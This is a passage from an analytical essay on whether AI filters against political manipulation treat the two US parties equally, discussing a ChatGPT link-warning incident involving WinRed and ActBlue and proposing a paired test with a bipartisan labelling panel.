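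Barnes suggests a browser extension that would rewrite text and video to convey the same ideas without the charisma or rhetoric, but this has the same difficulty. For example, the conservative version of GPT-3.5 produced the phrase "supporting our veterans who have sacrificed so much". The extension could cut the mention of sacrifice as emotional language, but for many people the sacrifice is the reason to spend the money.

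Even a filter that uses a fixed list of techniques can affect the parties unequally. One party may use a technique more often, just as Democrats in Congress posted more of the tweets that Perspective scored as toxic. The model might also detect a technique more readily in one side's messages. People checked 5 percent of GPT-4's technique labels and found that 96 percent of those checked were accurate, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether the errors were evenly split between the parties.

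Labelling suspicious messages instead of blocking them would let people read everything, but labels may not protect them much. About 54 percent of the participants who talked to a biased version recognised the bias, and they were influenced about as much as those who didn't. This comparison wasn't randomised and may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, so it is only a reason to test labels before relying on them.

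The same study also casts doubt on using a "neutral" assistant as the standard for a filter. The neutral version of GPT-3.5 scored as centrist on the Political Compass Test and declined to take a stance on 76 percent of its questions. Yet when participants asked it about obscure policies that liberals usually support, both Democrats and Republicans became more favourable to them. These shifts may have been reasonable responses to new information, but a developer couldn't tell from the model's questionnaire score whether they were.

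### ChatGPT's warnings about donation links

In March 2026, ChatGPT warned users that links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, might be unsafe, but gave no such warning for similar links to ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent. OpenAI blamed a technical glitch, according to *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The entry's summary is AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official view, so its suggestion of "potential election interference" deserves little weight.

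The warnings were about the safety of links, not whether a party's appeals were manipulative, but they show how a protective system can disadvantage one party without assessing any political content.

One possible explanation is a link check that OpenAI describes. It tests whether the exact address has already appeared publicly on the web, because a new address could carry information from the user's conversation to another company. It doesn't assess whether the website is trustworthy. If the check can't find the address, ChatGPT may show a warning headed "Check this link is safe". If OpenAI's records included many ActBlue addresses and few WinRed ones, this politically neutral rule would produce warnings mostly on Republican fundraising links. That would fit OpenAI's explanation, but it doesn't establish what went wrong.

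A donor who saw the warning had no reason to think about web records and might reasonably have concluded that WinRed was a scam. Developers could catch many failures like this by testing the system before each update on matched links, such as the two parties' donation pages and candidates' websites. This would be far easier than testing for bias in judgements of manipulation, because nobody disputes that both parties' genuine donation pages should pass.

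### A direct test

Neither the audits of hate classifiers nor Fisher and colleagues' experiment measured whether models call one party's messages manipulative more readily than the other's. Their results give reasons to expect a gap but don't establish its size or direction. A direct test would combine a paired design with labels that both parties accept.

Researchers could start with fundraising appeals, petitions and adverts, and write two versions of each that differ only in which party they support. Some pairs would be honest, and others would use a specific trick, such as a false deadline or a misleading statistic. They could invent the candidates and facts, as Schuster and colleagues did, so that no claim is true of one party and false of the other. For subjects such as abortion, where swapping the party isn't enough, researchers could write opposing messages that use the same technique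 and ask people from both sides whether the messages are equally fair.

A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would then label the messages using a written definition of manipulation. Each person would see only one message from each pair, so that they couldn't guess the test's purpose and adjust their answers. A message would count as manipulative, or as honest, only if most members from each party agreed. X applies a similar principle to Community Notes.

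The researchers could also use the panel's individual labels to measure bias in people. If Democrats called the Republican version of a message manipulative more often than the Democratic version, and Republicans did the opposite, the researchers could compare those gaps with the filter's. They might find that a filter with a noticeable lean is still fairer than most of the people it protects.

Messages on which the parties disagreed would need their own category. Leaving them out would make the filter look better than it is, because a political lean probably matters most where people dispute the correct label. The researchers couldn't count mistakes on these messages, but they could still report how often the filter flagged each side's version.

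The test would run every version through the filter several times, using a fresh session each time. Comparing runs with and without the sender's name would show how distrust of particular sources affects the filter's judgments. Comparing runs that describe the user as liberal with runs that describe the user as conservative would show whether those judgments shift to match the user's politics.

The test would need about 490 honest pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap in the earlier example, between false positive rates of 4 and 8 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. This assumes that the filter wrongly flags both versions of 1 percent of the pairs, only the side A version of 3 percent, and only the side B version of 7 percent. The test would need more pairs if many of them came from the same few templates. Comparing how much manipulation the filter catches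 on each side would require a separate set of manipulative pairs.

Because a paired test can't detect the effect of topics, the researchers should also collect messages that each party sent to voters and have the same panel label them. If the filter passed the paired test but blocked far more of one party's honest messages in this collection, the researchers could check whether the mistakes were concentrated in particular topics.

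For a small sample of messages, they could also check the panel's labels against Tarsney's definition. Participants would state a choice, read the message and choose again. They would then get arguments and evidence from all sides, take several days to consider them, and say which choice they endorsed. If messages that the panel called manipulative didn't usually move people away from those considered choices, a filter could match the panel perfectly and still do little to protect people from manipulation as Tarsney defines it.
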